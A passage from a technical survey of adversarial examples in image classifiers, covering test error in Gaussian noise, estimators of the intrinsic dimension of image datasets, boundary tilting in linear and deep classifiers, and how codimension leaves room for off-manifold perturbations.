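Concentration in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the classes are concentrated on sets more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier does exist, for the same reason as for the separated image classes of Yang and colleagues. In one of their examples, the data lie on a sphere. The first class is spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1 from a point P, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The density at P is infinite, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes, and an attacker who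 can move points by 0.01 can change the classification of only 10% of the first class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second.

Pal and colleagues stress that their theorem does not contradict the earlier ones, which require the data to be spread out. Their theorem also gives no method for finding the robust classifier, and training may not find it. For example, the two concentric spheres have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so a classifier with its boundary midway between them withstands every perturbation below 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from these spheres, and it still had errors close to typical points.

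### Errors in random noise

All of these results concern the distribution of the data themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the same geometry to images with random noise, which are almost entirely off the manifold. Suppose that each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise then has the same standard deviation σ along every direction in the image space, including the one that leads straight to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), so

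$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% in noise means the boundary is 2.33σ away, however many pixels the image has. But the noise itself has a length of about σ√D, which is 388σ for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary therefore needs a perturbation about 167 times shorter than the random noise, which crosses the boundary only 1% of the time.

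The formula also explains why perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel fooled the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues when larger random noise did not. Over 784 pixels, 0.058 per pixel gives an L2 norm of 1.6. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, a flat boundary at that distance would be 16 standard deviations away, and the noise would practically never cross it. A flat boundary can therefore explain the result without tiny pockets of errors.

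Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then compared the predicted distance to the nearest error with the distance found by projected gradient descent. The two distances were close for most images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with noise of σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the prediction for one class does not give the distance to the nearest error of any class.

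If the error rate μ is below one half, a theorem guarantees that the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. A flat boundary achieves this maximum, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to it. But the theorem does not apply to the original image without noise. A classifier could in principle be correct everywhere near the original and make all its errors further out, where nearly all the noisy copies lie.

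Off-manifold vulnerability can therefore be read as generalization error on a different distribution, noisy images. This explains why errors can be so close to a clean image even when the decision boundary does not have a strange shape. It also helps explain why, in the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the success rate of regular attacks barely changed as test error fell, since test error on clean images does not measure errors in noise. Generalizing to noisy images is hard even for networks trained on them. At σ = 0.15, one such network correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy CIFAR-10 training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

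This reading does not explain why networks make so many errors in noise that people can easily see through. It also depends on decision boundaries being roughly flat, which they aren't always. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was much harder to attack than a normal one, but it was less accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% compared with 96.9%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold its input pixels, which removes small changes but breaks the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error.

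The choice of distribution also matters. Any error is a generalization error on some distribution, so the claim is informative only because Ford and colleagues chose Gaussian noise in advance and the error rate in that noise predicted the distances to the nearest errors. Some other kinds of corruption do not follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy in several kinds of noise and blur, but reduced it from 86% to 55% on images with the most severe loss of contrast and from 77% to 44% in the thickest simulated fog.

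## Estimating the dimension of image data

Most of the arguments so far depend on the intrinsic dimension k, which determines how much of a random perturbation runs along the manifold and whether theorems about high-dimensional spheres apply to images. For FONTS, k is 6 because a program with six settings generates the images. For photographs, researchers have to estimate k from a finite sample, and published estimates for the same images can differ by a factor of ten.

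### Estimators based on neighbours

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) takes the K images nearest to a given one, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, and counts those with significant variance. A common rule, used in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025), counts a direction if its variance is more than 5% of the largest. The method assumes that the neighbourhood is small enough for the manifold to be nearly flat, and that any noise falls below the threshold. It also works badly if the data vary much more in some directions than others. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 4 in each of 50 others, the rule gives a dimension of 1, although the other 50 account for two-thirds of the variance.

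The maximum-likelihood estimator of Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel uses distances instead. It relies on the number of points within a distance r growing as rᵏ, where k is the dimension. Ma and colleagues used a version of it to detect adversarial examples. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies almost the same formula as Ma and colleagues to the pixel distances between each image and its m nearest neighbours, but divides by m − 1 instead of m. It then takes the harmonic mean of the local estimates to get one figure for the whole dataset, so estimates of 5 and 20 give 8 rather than 12.5. The estimator assumes that the density is constant and the manifold flat as far as the m-th neighbour. If this were true, the choice of m would not systematically change the estimate, but on CIFAR-10 the estimate rises from 13 with three neighbours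 to 26 with twenty.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, needs these assumptions to hold only as far as the second neighbour. Let μ be the distance to an image's second neighbour divided by the distance to its first. The probability that μ is greater than t is then t⁻ᵏ, whatever the density. The second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

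If F(μ) is the share of images with a ratio of at most μ, then −log(1 − F(μ)) = k log μ, so k is the slope of a straight line through the origin. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* sorts the N ratios from smallest to largest and fits the slope by least squares:

$$\hat k=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_{N-1}b_{N-1}}{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_{N-1}^2}$$

Here aᵢ is the logarithm of the i-th smallest ratio, and bᵢ is −log(1 − i/N).

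Suppose that five images have ratios of 1.05, 1.15, 1.25, 1.5 and 2. The formula leaves out the largest ratio because 1 − i/N is zero for it. The logarithms of the other four are 0.049, 0.140, 0.223 and 0.405, and the corresponding values of −log(1 − i/5) are 0.223, 0.511, 0.916 and 1.609. The products of these pairs add up to 0.939 and the squares of the log ratios add up to 0.236, so the estimated dimension is 0.939/0.236, or about 4.0.

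Because TwoNN uses the smallest possible neighbourhoods, curvature and uneven density affect it least, but noise affects it most. Noise spreads the data in all D directions, so at distances smaller than the noise, the data are D-dimensional. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added Gaussian noise to points on a five-dimensional sphere, all eight methods they tested gave higher estimates. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise, but the manifold is less flat across them. In their wider tests, more data did not solve the problem.

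### Estimators based on diffusion models

Some recent estimators use a trained diffusion model instead of neighbours. The model learns the score, the direction in which a noisy image's probability increases fastest. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that close to the manifold, and for very little noise, the score points straight at the nearest point on the manifold and is therefore normal to it. Their method adds a little noise to an image 4D times, computes the score each time, and counts the independent directions that the scores span. This count estimates the codimension, so subtracting it from D gives an estimate of k. In a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it correctly gave 1,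 while a linear method gave 98.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use the density of the noisy data. Noise with standard deviation σ spreads the data over a distance of about σ in each of the D − k normal directions. Halving σ therefore doubles the density on a curve in a plane, and quadruples it on a curve in three-dimensional space. In general, the density ϱ at a point x on the manifold satisfies

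$$\log\varrho_\sigma(x)\approx(k-D)\log\sigma+\text{constant}$$

The slope is k − D. Their estimator, FLIPD, computes this slope directly from a single diffusion model and is fast enough for the large image generator Stable Diffusion. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates k with less computation, from the model's error in removing noise. The model can remove noise that pushes an image off the manifold, but not noise that turns it into another plausible image, so its squared error, in units of the noise variance, is at least about k.

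These methods tolerate uneven density if σ is small enough. The choice of σ also sets the scale, since variation much smaller than σ has little effect on the slope. But the theory holds only as σ approaches zero, and the network's errors add to the uncertainty, as *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) points out. On photographs, FLIPD's estimates depended on the type of network, and Kamkari and colleagues recommend them only as a measure of relative complexity.

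### Estimates for image datasets

The ranges in the table are for different numbers of neighbours. LSUN is a large collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

| Images | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 | Haldar and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 | – | 7–13 | 15 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, digit 1 only | 784 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 13.0 | Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux |
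| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 | Haldar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | – | 13–26 | 11 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet, dogs and churches | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 | Haldar and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | – | 26–43 | – | Pope and colleagues |
| LSUN, single classes | 150,528 | – | – | about 45 | *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* |

All of these estimates are far below the number of pixel values, but they are otherwise inconsistent. Local PCA even gives MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that when photographs differ strongly in a few respects, such as overall brightness, the 5% rule would leave out many weaker directions.

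TwoNN has given both 11 and 31.7 for CIFAR-10, and a few extreme ratios could explain the difference. In the example with five images, the ratio of 1.5 alone contributes about 70% of both sums. By the same formula, if 20 out of 50,000 images each had a near-duplicate that raised their ratio to 10, an estimate of 30 would fall to about 17. The result therefore depends on whether the software discards the largest ratios. Pope and colleagues considered TwoNN unreliable on images, partly because it gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-100. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) follows them in using maximum likelihood by default.

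Diffusion models give much higher estimates. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and says that maximum likelihood severely underestimates the dimension of images. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux expected 8 to 11 dimensions for the digit 1, but that range is itself an estimate. Their eight methods gave values from 7.9 to 84.7. The highest came from a curvature-corrected version of local PCA, which had been one of the best methods on synthetic manifolds.

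Another test used images of a sculpted face that vary only in camera position (two parameters) and lighting (one), so the dimension should be 3. TwoNN gave 3.5, maximum likelihood 4.3, local PCA 10.1 and the curvature-corrected version of local PCA 25.7. These results are a good reason to distrust the PCA methods on images, but they do not show that the neighbour-based methods work when the dimension is high.

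The uncertainty in k affects the earlier comparison with random noise. If k is 13 on MNIST, 1.7% of the noise's squared length lies along the manifold, and the noise is about 7° from perpendicular to it. If k is 152, the share is 19% and the angle is 26°. The codimension is over 600 in both cases.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

With 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got average dimension estimates of 13.5 from maximum likelihood and 15.9 from TwoNN. On a 5-dimensional sphere, both averages were within 0.3 of the true value.

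The estimates are too low because neighbours are far apart in high dimensions. If N points fill a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains one point on average has sides of length N^(−1/k). With 50,000 points, this is 0.004 in two dimensions but 0.58 in twenty. A ball large enough to contain a few neighbours then extends past the edge of the data or, on a sphere, to where the surface has curved away. The number of points inside it therefore grows more slowly than rᵏ, where r is the ball's radius, which lowers the estimate. Halving the spacing in twenty dimensions would take about a million times as many points. Local PCA is less affected because it can work with little more than k neighbours, and it gave 19.8 on the 20-dimensional sphere.

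Pope and colleagues tested maximum likelihood on dog pictures from a GAN with a 128-number code. They held some of the numbers fixed, so k could be no larger than the count of free numbers. With 10,000 images, the estimates were 6 to 12 for 8 free numbers, 16 to 28 for 32, and 20 to 32 for both 64 and 128. The estimator probably can't distinguish dimensions above about 30 with this much data, though the true dimension of the GAN's images could also be below 128. The ImageNet estimates of 26 to 43 came from more images, but they are close enough to that limit that the true dimension could be much higher.

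In another test, Pope and colleagues added random noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a dimension of at least 256. The estimates were only 20 to 28. Part of the problem is again a lack of data, but they also note that the differences between photographs may be larger than the noise. Neighbour-based methods measure dimension at the scale of the distance between neighbouring images, which is usually much larger than an adversarial perturbation. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.05 at every value are 2.8 apart, while the attacks by Shamir and colleagues moved images by 0.3 on average. The estimates therefore don't measure how many directions the data vary in at the scale of an attack.

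### Testing the manifold hypothesis

An estimator returns a number even if the data do not lie near any manifold. The manifold hypothesis can be tested only if it limits how long and how sharply curved the manifold may be, because some smooth curve passes through every image in any finite collection. Pope and colleagues cite work by Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan for principled algorithms that can verify the hypothesis. The usual evidence for ordinary image collections is less formal. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two arguments for it. The first is that random pixels almost never form a picture. This shows that images are rare, but a rare set need not be a manifold. The second is that small changes in brightness or contrast connect each image to many similar ones, which shows that images vary along some directions but not that there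 are only a few.

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems too strict for a dataset that includes both 1s and 8s. Bradley Brown and others have proposed that images lie on a union of manifolds with different dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues adopt this view and define the local intrinsic dimension of an image as the dimension of the manifold that contains it. The diffusion estimates of 66 and 152 for different digits are consistent with this view. Stanczuk and colleagues applied the diffusion method to a union of a 10-dimensional and a 30-dimensional sphere and got 10 and 31, so the method can in principle detect such a structure. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses local dimension to separate the manifolds and trains a generator for each one.

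The pieces may not correspond to classes. Using maximum likelihood, Haldar and colleagues estimated a dimension of 18.3 for CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, 24.4 for trucks, and 27.7 for the whole dataset. If every image's nearest neighbours were in its own class, adding the other classes would not change any local estimate, and the overall estimate would be an average of the class estimates. The higher overall estimate suggests that many neighbours come from other classes, so the classes are not clearly separated at this density of data.

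### Dimension, sample size and vulnerability

In theory, the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between two classes grows exponentially with k and does not depend on D. Pope and colleagues tested this by training networks to distinguish two dog breeds in GAN images. The networks needed more images to reach a given test error when more numbers in the GAN's code were free to vary. Enlarging the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels barely changed how many they needed. Networks also tended to need more examples on real datasets with higher estimated dimensions, with some exceptions at small sample sizes.

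The GAN experiment is the best evidence, since it varies k and D separately. Comparisons between real datasets are weaker evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways. CIFAR-100, for example, has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. Its estimated dimension is slightly lower, but the best published accuracy on it at the time was 93.5%, compared with 99.4% on CIFAR-10.

The link between intrinsic dimension and vulnerability is less clear. Laurent Amsaleg and others argued in 2017 that a higher dimension makes it easier to fool a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. In k dimensions, the j-th neighbour is about j^(1/k) times as far away as the first. The 100th neighbour is ten times as far away as the first if k = 2, but only 1.1 times as far if k = 50. The directions to different neighbours are also nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so when k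 = 50, moving less than a tenth of the way towards the 100th neighbour makes it the nearest. But this step is small only compared with the distance between examples, which increases with k if the number of examples stays the same. The argument also does not cover neural networks.

Haldar and colleagues found the opposite in simulations with small neural networks, which became more robust as k increased with D fixed at 2,000. Their design may explain part of this result. They placed the cluster centres at a typical distance of √k from the origin and kept the spread within each cluster about the same, so quadrupling k doubled the distance between clusters. Raising k at a fixed D also lowers the codimension, and the experiment can't separate the effect of lower codimension from that of greater distance between clusters.

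The dimension of the data also can't explain why some networks are much more robust than others on the same images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies range from 0% to over 70%.

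## Decision boundaries tilted towards the data

Two classifiers can give the same answer on every image in a dataset and still differ greatly in the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. Tanay and Griffin explained this by the angle at which a decision boundary cuts through the data. They worked this out in detail for linear classifiers and proposed that something similar happens in deep networks.

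### The case against linearity

Tanay and Griffin tested the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They trained one SVM to tell 3s from 7s on ordinary MNIST digits, and another on the same digits enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling each SVM on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155 respectively. The perturbation was therefore almost as visible in images with 50 times as many pixels.

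This rules out the number of pixels alone as a cause. It is weaker evidence against the linear account in general, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. If pixel values and weights were independent and averaged zero, the output would typically grow with the square root of the number of pixels, while the change an attacker can cause would grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

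Their other counterexample uses 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the SVM had weights near zero on the noisy half and roughly equal weights on the solid half. An attack that follows these weights turns a black half grey, and reaches the boundary only when the grey is halfway to white, where a person would also be unsure. Small changes add up across the pixels, but so does the score they have to cancel. Changing all 5,000 pixels in the solid half by 0.25 shifts the output by 1,250 times the weight of one pixel, but reaching the boundary takes a shift of 2,500 times that weight.

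Tanay and Griffin also pointed out that the perturbations that fooled linear classifiers on MNIST were plainly visible and resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. Those that fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network, on ImageNet photographs were barely visible and looked like noise. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had regularized the MNIST classifiers more strongly than was best for accuracy, and their later experiments show that the strength of regularization makes a large difference.

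### Rotating the boundary

Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class to the left of the origin and the other to the right. A vertical boundary through the origin separates them perfectly. If the boundary rotates by an angle t, the unit vector perpendicular to it becomes (cos t, sin t), and the signed distance from a point to the boundary is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=x_1\cos t+x_2\sin t$$

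For the data, x₂ is zero, so the distance is x₁ cos t. This has the same sign as x₁ for every t below 90°, so the classifier still labels every data point correctly. But the point (1, 0), which was 1 unit from the boundary before the tilt, is now cos t away. At 60° the distance is 0.5, and at 89° it is 0.017.

The shortest perturbation that takes (1, 0) to the boundary is (−cos² t, −sin t cos t). At 89° this is (−0.0003, −0.0174), which is almost entirely vertical, and the data do not vary in that direction. To reach the boundary along the horizontal axis, the point would still have to move a full unit. This tilted, straight boundary therefore produces off-manifold adversarial examples without any test errors.

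Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so tilting has a cost. Suppose that the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with a standard deviation along the tilting direction that is r times the standard deviation across it. When the tilt increases from t₁ to t₂, the share of the data whose label changes is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(r\tan t_2)-\arctan(r\tan t_1)\Big]$$

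With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the distance from a point on the axis to the boundary by 84%. Tilting it further, to 89°, raises the share of changed labels to 1.8%. The less the data vary in a direction, the further a boundary can tilt along it before the errors become noticeable.

### Adversarial strength

Tanay and Griffin wanted to measure vulnerability without choosing a limit on the perturbation. They used mirror images: start from an image, go straight to the boundary, and continue for the same distance on the other side. If a classifier separates two classes by the features that really distinguish them, the mirror image of a typical member of one class should look like a member of the other. This is exactly what happens with the half-black and half-white images. Let i and j be the average images of the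 two classes, and let m be the mirror image of i. The adversarial strength is

$$s=\arctan\frac{\|j-m\|}{\|i-m\|}$$

It is zero if m coincides with j and approaches 90° as m gets close to i, in which case a tiny perturbation is enough to reverse the classifier's answer.

A nearest-centroid classifier assigns each image to the class whose average is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the class averages i and j, at a right angle to the line joining them, so m, the reflection of i in the boundary, equals j and the strength is zero. For any other flat boundary through the midpoint, the deviation angle δ is the angle between the perpendicular to the boundary and the line from i to j. If each average lies at distance a from the midpoint, then i lies at distance a cos δ from the boundary, and ‖i − m‖ = 2a cos δ. Reflection does not change the distance from the midpoint, so i, j and m all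 lie on a circle with the line from i to j as its diameter. The triangle they form therefore has a right angle at m, so ‖j − m‖ = 2a sin δ. The ratio ‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖ is tan δ, and the adversarial strength is δ.

In the two-dimensional example, if the class averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the strength equals the tilt t. If a boundary doesn't pass through the midpoint between the averages, the class closer to the boundary has stronger adversarial examples than the other.

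The measure is convenient, but by convention it gives the nearest-centroid classifier a strength of zero even when that classifier has adversarial examples, as Tanay and Griffin acknowledge. It also uses only the average images, so it doesn't measure how many individual images an attacker could get misclassified.

Nearest-centroid classifiers are often inaccurate, so some deviation can be worthwhile. To separate useful deviation from useless deviation, Tanay and Griffin take the most accurate linear classifier as a reference, choosing the one with the smallest deviation angle if several are equally accurate. They then sort adversarial examples into three types:

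- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate no more than the reference does. Here the extra vulnerability can be the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate more than the reference does. The extra tilt gains nothing, because a classifier that is at least as accurate and harder to fool exists.

### Regularization in linear classifiers

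Why would training ever produce a tilt that gains nothing? Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, and an SVM's training objective shows how this can happen. The SVM minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_n\max(0,\,1-y_ns_n)$$

where w is the list of weights, sₙ is the score of the n-th training image, and yₙ is its label, +1 or −1. The first term is the regularization, which keeps the weights small, and a low C makes it dominate. The scores are then so small that every image contributes to the sum, and the best weights are w = C Σ yₙxₙ. If the classes are equally large, these weights point from one class average to the other, as in a nearest-centroid classifier. With a high C, images that already score well drop out of the sum, and the few that are hardest to separate determine the boundary.

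To see the effect, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with completely random ones, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 2.5%. They also trained SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven values of C between 0.00001 and 10. The third column of the table gives cos δ, calculated from their angles. It is the distance from the class averages to the boundary, as a fraction of that distance for a nearest-centroid classifier.

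| Data and training | Deviation angle | Relative distance to boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, regularized | 2.9° | 0.999 | 2.2% on training data |
| Half-noise images, unregularized | 87° | 0.05 | 0% on training data |
| MNIST, strongest regularization | 4.3° | 0.997 | test error above its minimum |
| MNIST, weakest regularization | 83° | 0.13 | near 0% on training data, test error above its minimum |
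| MNIST, each pixel rescaled | 86° | 0.08 | 1.2% on test data |
| MNIST, each principal component rescaled | about 90° | almost 0 | 1.5% on test data |

Without regularization, the SVM separated even the random images by using a direction that happened to distinguish them in the training set. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, as GoogLeNet's do, although the SVM is linear. On MNIST, the deviation angle increased steadily with C, while the test error was lowest at C = 0.01 and rose on either side. Above that value, the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. Regularization therefore reduces the tilt, but the strongest setting, which gave the smallest angle, was less accurate than C = 0.01.

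The SVMs never tilted along directions in which the training images do not vary. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images in which the coefficients of the two classes cancel, so its component along any such direction is zero. An SVM trained on data lying exactly on the horizontal axis would learn the vertical boundary, and it could tilt only if the data also varied slightly in the vertical direction.

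The last two rows of the table don't fit well with the claim that a strong tilt is a symptom of overfitting. Rescaling gives every pixel, or every principal component, the same variance, which greatly magnifies directions that hardly varied before. Tanay and Griffin chose C to maximize performance in both cases, and both classifiers generalized well, with slightly lower test error than without rescaling. But their boundaries tilted almost completely, and with rescaled components a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the classification. Tanay and Griffin concluded that this kind of regularization prevents tilting only if it acts directly on pixel values. That is a serious limitation for deep networks, where most weights act on internal features.

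Later work compared weight decay, which penalizes large weights, with adversarial training. In a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖, so training on perturbed images also discourages large weights. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues for weight decay in linear models because it remains stable at any strength, whereas adversarial training works only for small perturbations. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) extends the comparison to small neural networks, where strong weight decay acts as a simple form of adversarial training. It also notes that a network's boundary is not flat, so a single angle no longer determines the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

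### Tests on deep networks

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a multilayer network's decision boundary can be tilted. They altered a trained network so that it became much easier to fool but kept the same test accuracy. Because they introduced the tilt on purpose, their result does not show that ordinary training produces one. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found a tilt after ordinary training in a two-layer network that separated two clusters of points in a plane, and conjectured that adversarial training removes it.

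*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* provides the best evidence from realistic networks on whether a boundary can come close to the data without affecting accuracy. It tests whether the distance from images to the boundary predicts which networks generalize best, using eight groups of image classifiers. A search in any direction gave distances that predicted very little, with an average score of 5.7 on a measure of shared information. Restricting the search to the principal components with the most variance raised the score to 28.1. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, distances along low-variance components were negatively correlated with accuracy. Boundary tilting predicts this pattern, since accuracy should depend on where the boundary crosses the directions in which the data vary most. However, the restricted search scored only 4.8 in one group.

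The same thesis measured how adversarial perturbations for twelve networks are distributed over the principal components of the images. The leading components, which account for 70% of the variance, received about 1% of the perturbation or less. The trailing components, which account for the last 1% of the variance, received 40% to 80%. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) cites a similar finding by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, that adversarial images vary more than clean ones along the later components.

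These shares are weaker evidence for tilting than they appear, because trailing components far outnumber leading ones and a random direction would also lie mostly in the trailing components. The middle components still contributed most individually, and the MNIST SVMs similarly made no use of directions with zero variance in the data.

Sensitivity to a low-variance direction is also not always a fault. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* gives an example in which the first coordinate is the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The first coordinate varies least, but it is the only one the correct classifier uses. That classifier's deviation angle is zero, so Tanay and Griffin's measure correctly indicates no tilt, while a count of low-variance components would wrongly indicate one.

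The boundaries of deep networks differ in shape from those in the linear picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly, and for a normally trained network the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. One flat boundary could not produce this, because any direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries between an image's class and the others, so it allows at most nine such directions.

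Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundaries curve both towards and away from the image. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that many images share the directions in which the boundary curves most, and that adversarial perturbations lie along these directions much more than random noise does. A tilted plane would also give different images the same harmful directions, but it would not curve.

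Overfitting is a much more doubtful explanation for the tilt in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized this based on how similar the perturbations look, and admitted that nobody knew how to regularize deep networks effectively. More training data should help if overfitting were the cause, but it barely reduced the success of regular attacks in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, and the network of Kindermans and Staats was easy to fool despite its huge training set. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, perturbations were spread over the components in much the same way for the best and median networks in each group, and only some of the worst networks differed slightly. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than test accuracy did, and left the connection with overfitting to future work.

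*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* objects more broadly that no account based on leaving the manifold can be complete, because adversarial examples also exist on it. This limits how much boundary tilting can explain but does not contradict it. A boundary could also tilt without overfitting if training does little to correct a network's weights in directions where the data barely vary.

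## How codimension makes room for off-manifold perturbations

A decision boundary can lie at any distance from the data in a direction in which the data do not vary, without causing any test errors. The number of these directions grows with the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this is a key reason why adversarial examples are so common. They support this with theorems about volume and sample size, and with experiments on data whose manifold is known exactly.

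### The tube and the decision axis

The tube of radius ε around a class manifold is the set of all points within ε of the manifold. A robust classifier has to be correct everywhere in this tube. In three dimensions, the tube around a curve is a pipe, and the tube around a flat sheet is a slab of thickness 2ε.

The gap between the classes limits how large ε can be. The decision axis is the set of points with no single nearest class, and the reach is the shortest distance from the data to this axis. For two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, the decision axis is the circle of radius 2, and the reach is 1. If ε is smaller than the reach, the decision axis is a boundary that classifies every tube correctly, much as in Yang and colleagues' argument about separated classes. This holds at any codimension, so the question is whether training finds such a boundary.

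The two circles also show how a classifier can be perfect on the manifold and wrong in the tube. Place them in a space with m extra coordinates z₁ to zₘ, all of which are zero for the data. Let r be the distance from the centre in the plane of the circles, and suppose that the classifier chooses the inner class whenever the score

$$(2-r)+c\,(z_1+z_2+\dots+z_m)$$

is positive. This is correct for every data point, whatever the value of c. But an attacker who changes all the extra coordinates equally, moving a distance ε in total, changes the score by cε√m. A point on the inner circle has a score of 1, so with c = 0.1 the attacker has to move 10 units if there is one extra coordinate, but only 0.5 if there are 400. No training or test point reveals the problem, because z₁ to zₘ are zero for all of them.

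The decision axis also depends on the norm. For concentric spheres of radii 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the L2 decision axis is 1 unit from the inner sphere everywhere. The L∞ decision axis comes within an L2 distance of 0.1 of the inner sphere, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. A boundary that is ideal against L∞ attacks can therefore be weak against L2 attacks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks was only 35% accurate under L2 attacks. The spheres have codimension 1, so this weakness does not require high codimension.

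### How little of the tube the training balls cover

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier correct in a ball of radius ε around each training point, which is not the same as the whole tube. To compare the two volumes, let Vₙ be the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The balls around N training points have a total volume of at most N V_D ε^D, with equality if none of them overlap. The tube contains a (D − k)-dimensional ball of normal directions at each point of the manifold, so its volume is about V_{D−k} ε^{D−k} times vol(M), the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. The share of the tube that the balls cover is therefore at most

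$$\frac{V_D}{V_{D-k}}\cdot\frac{N\epsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}\;\approx\;\left(\frac{2\pi}{D-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{N\epsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}$$

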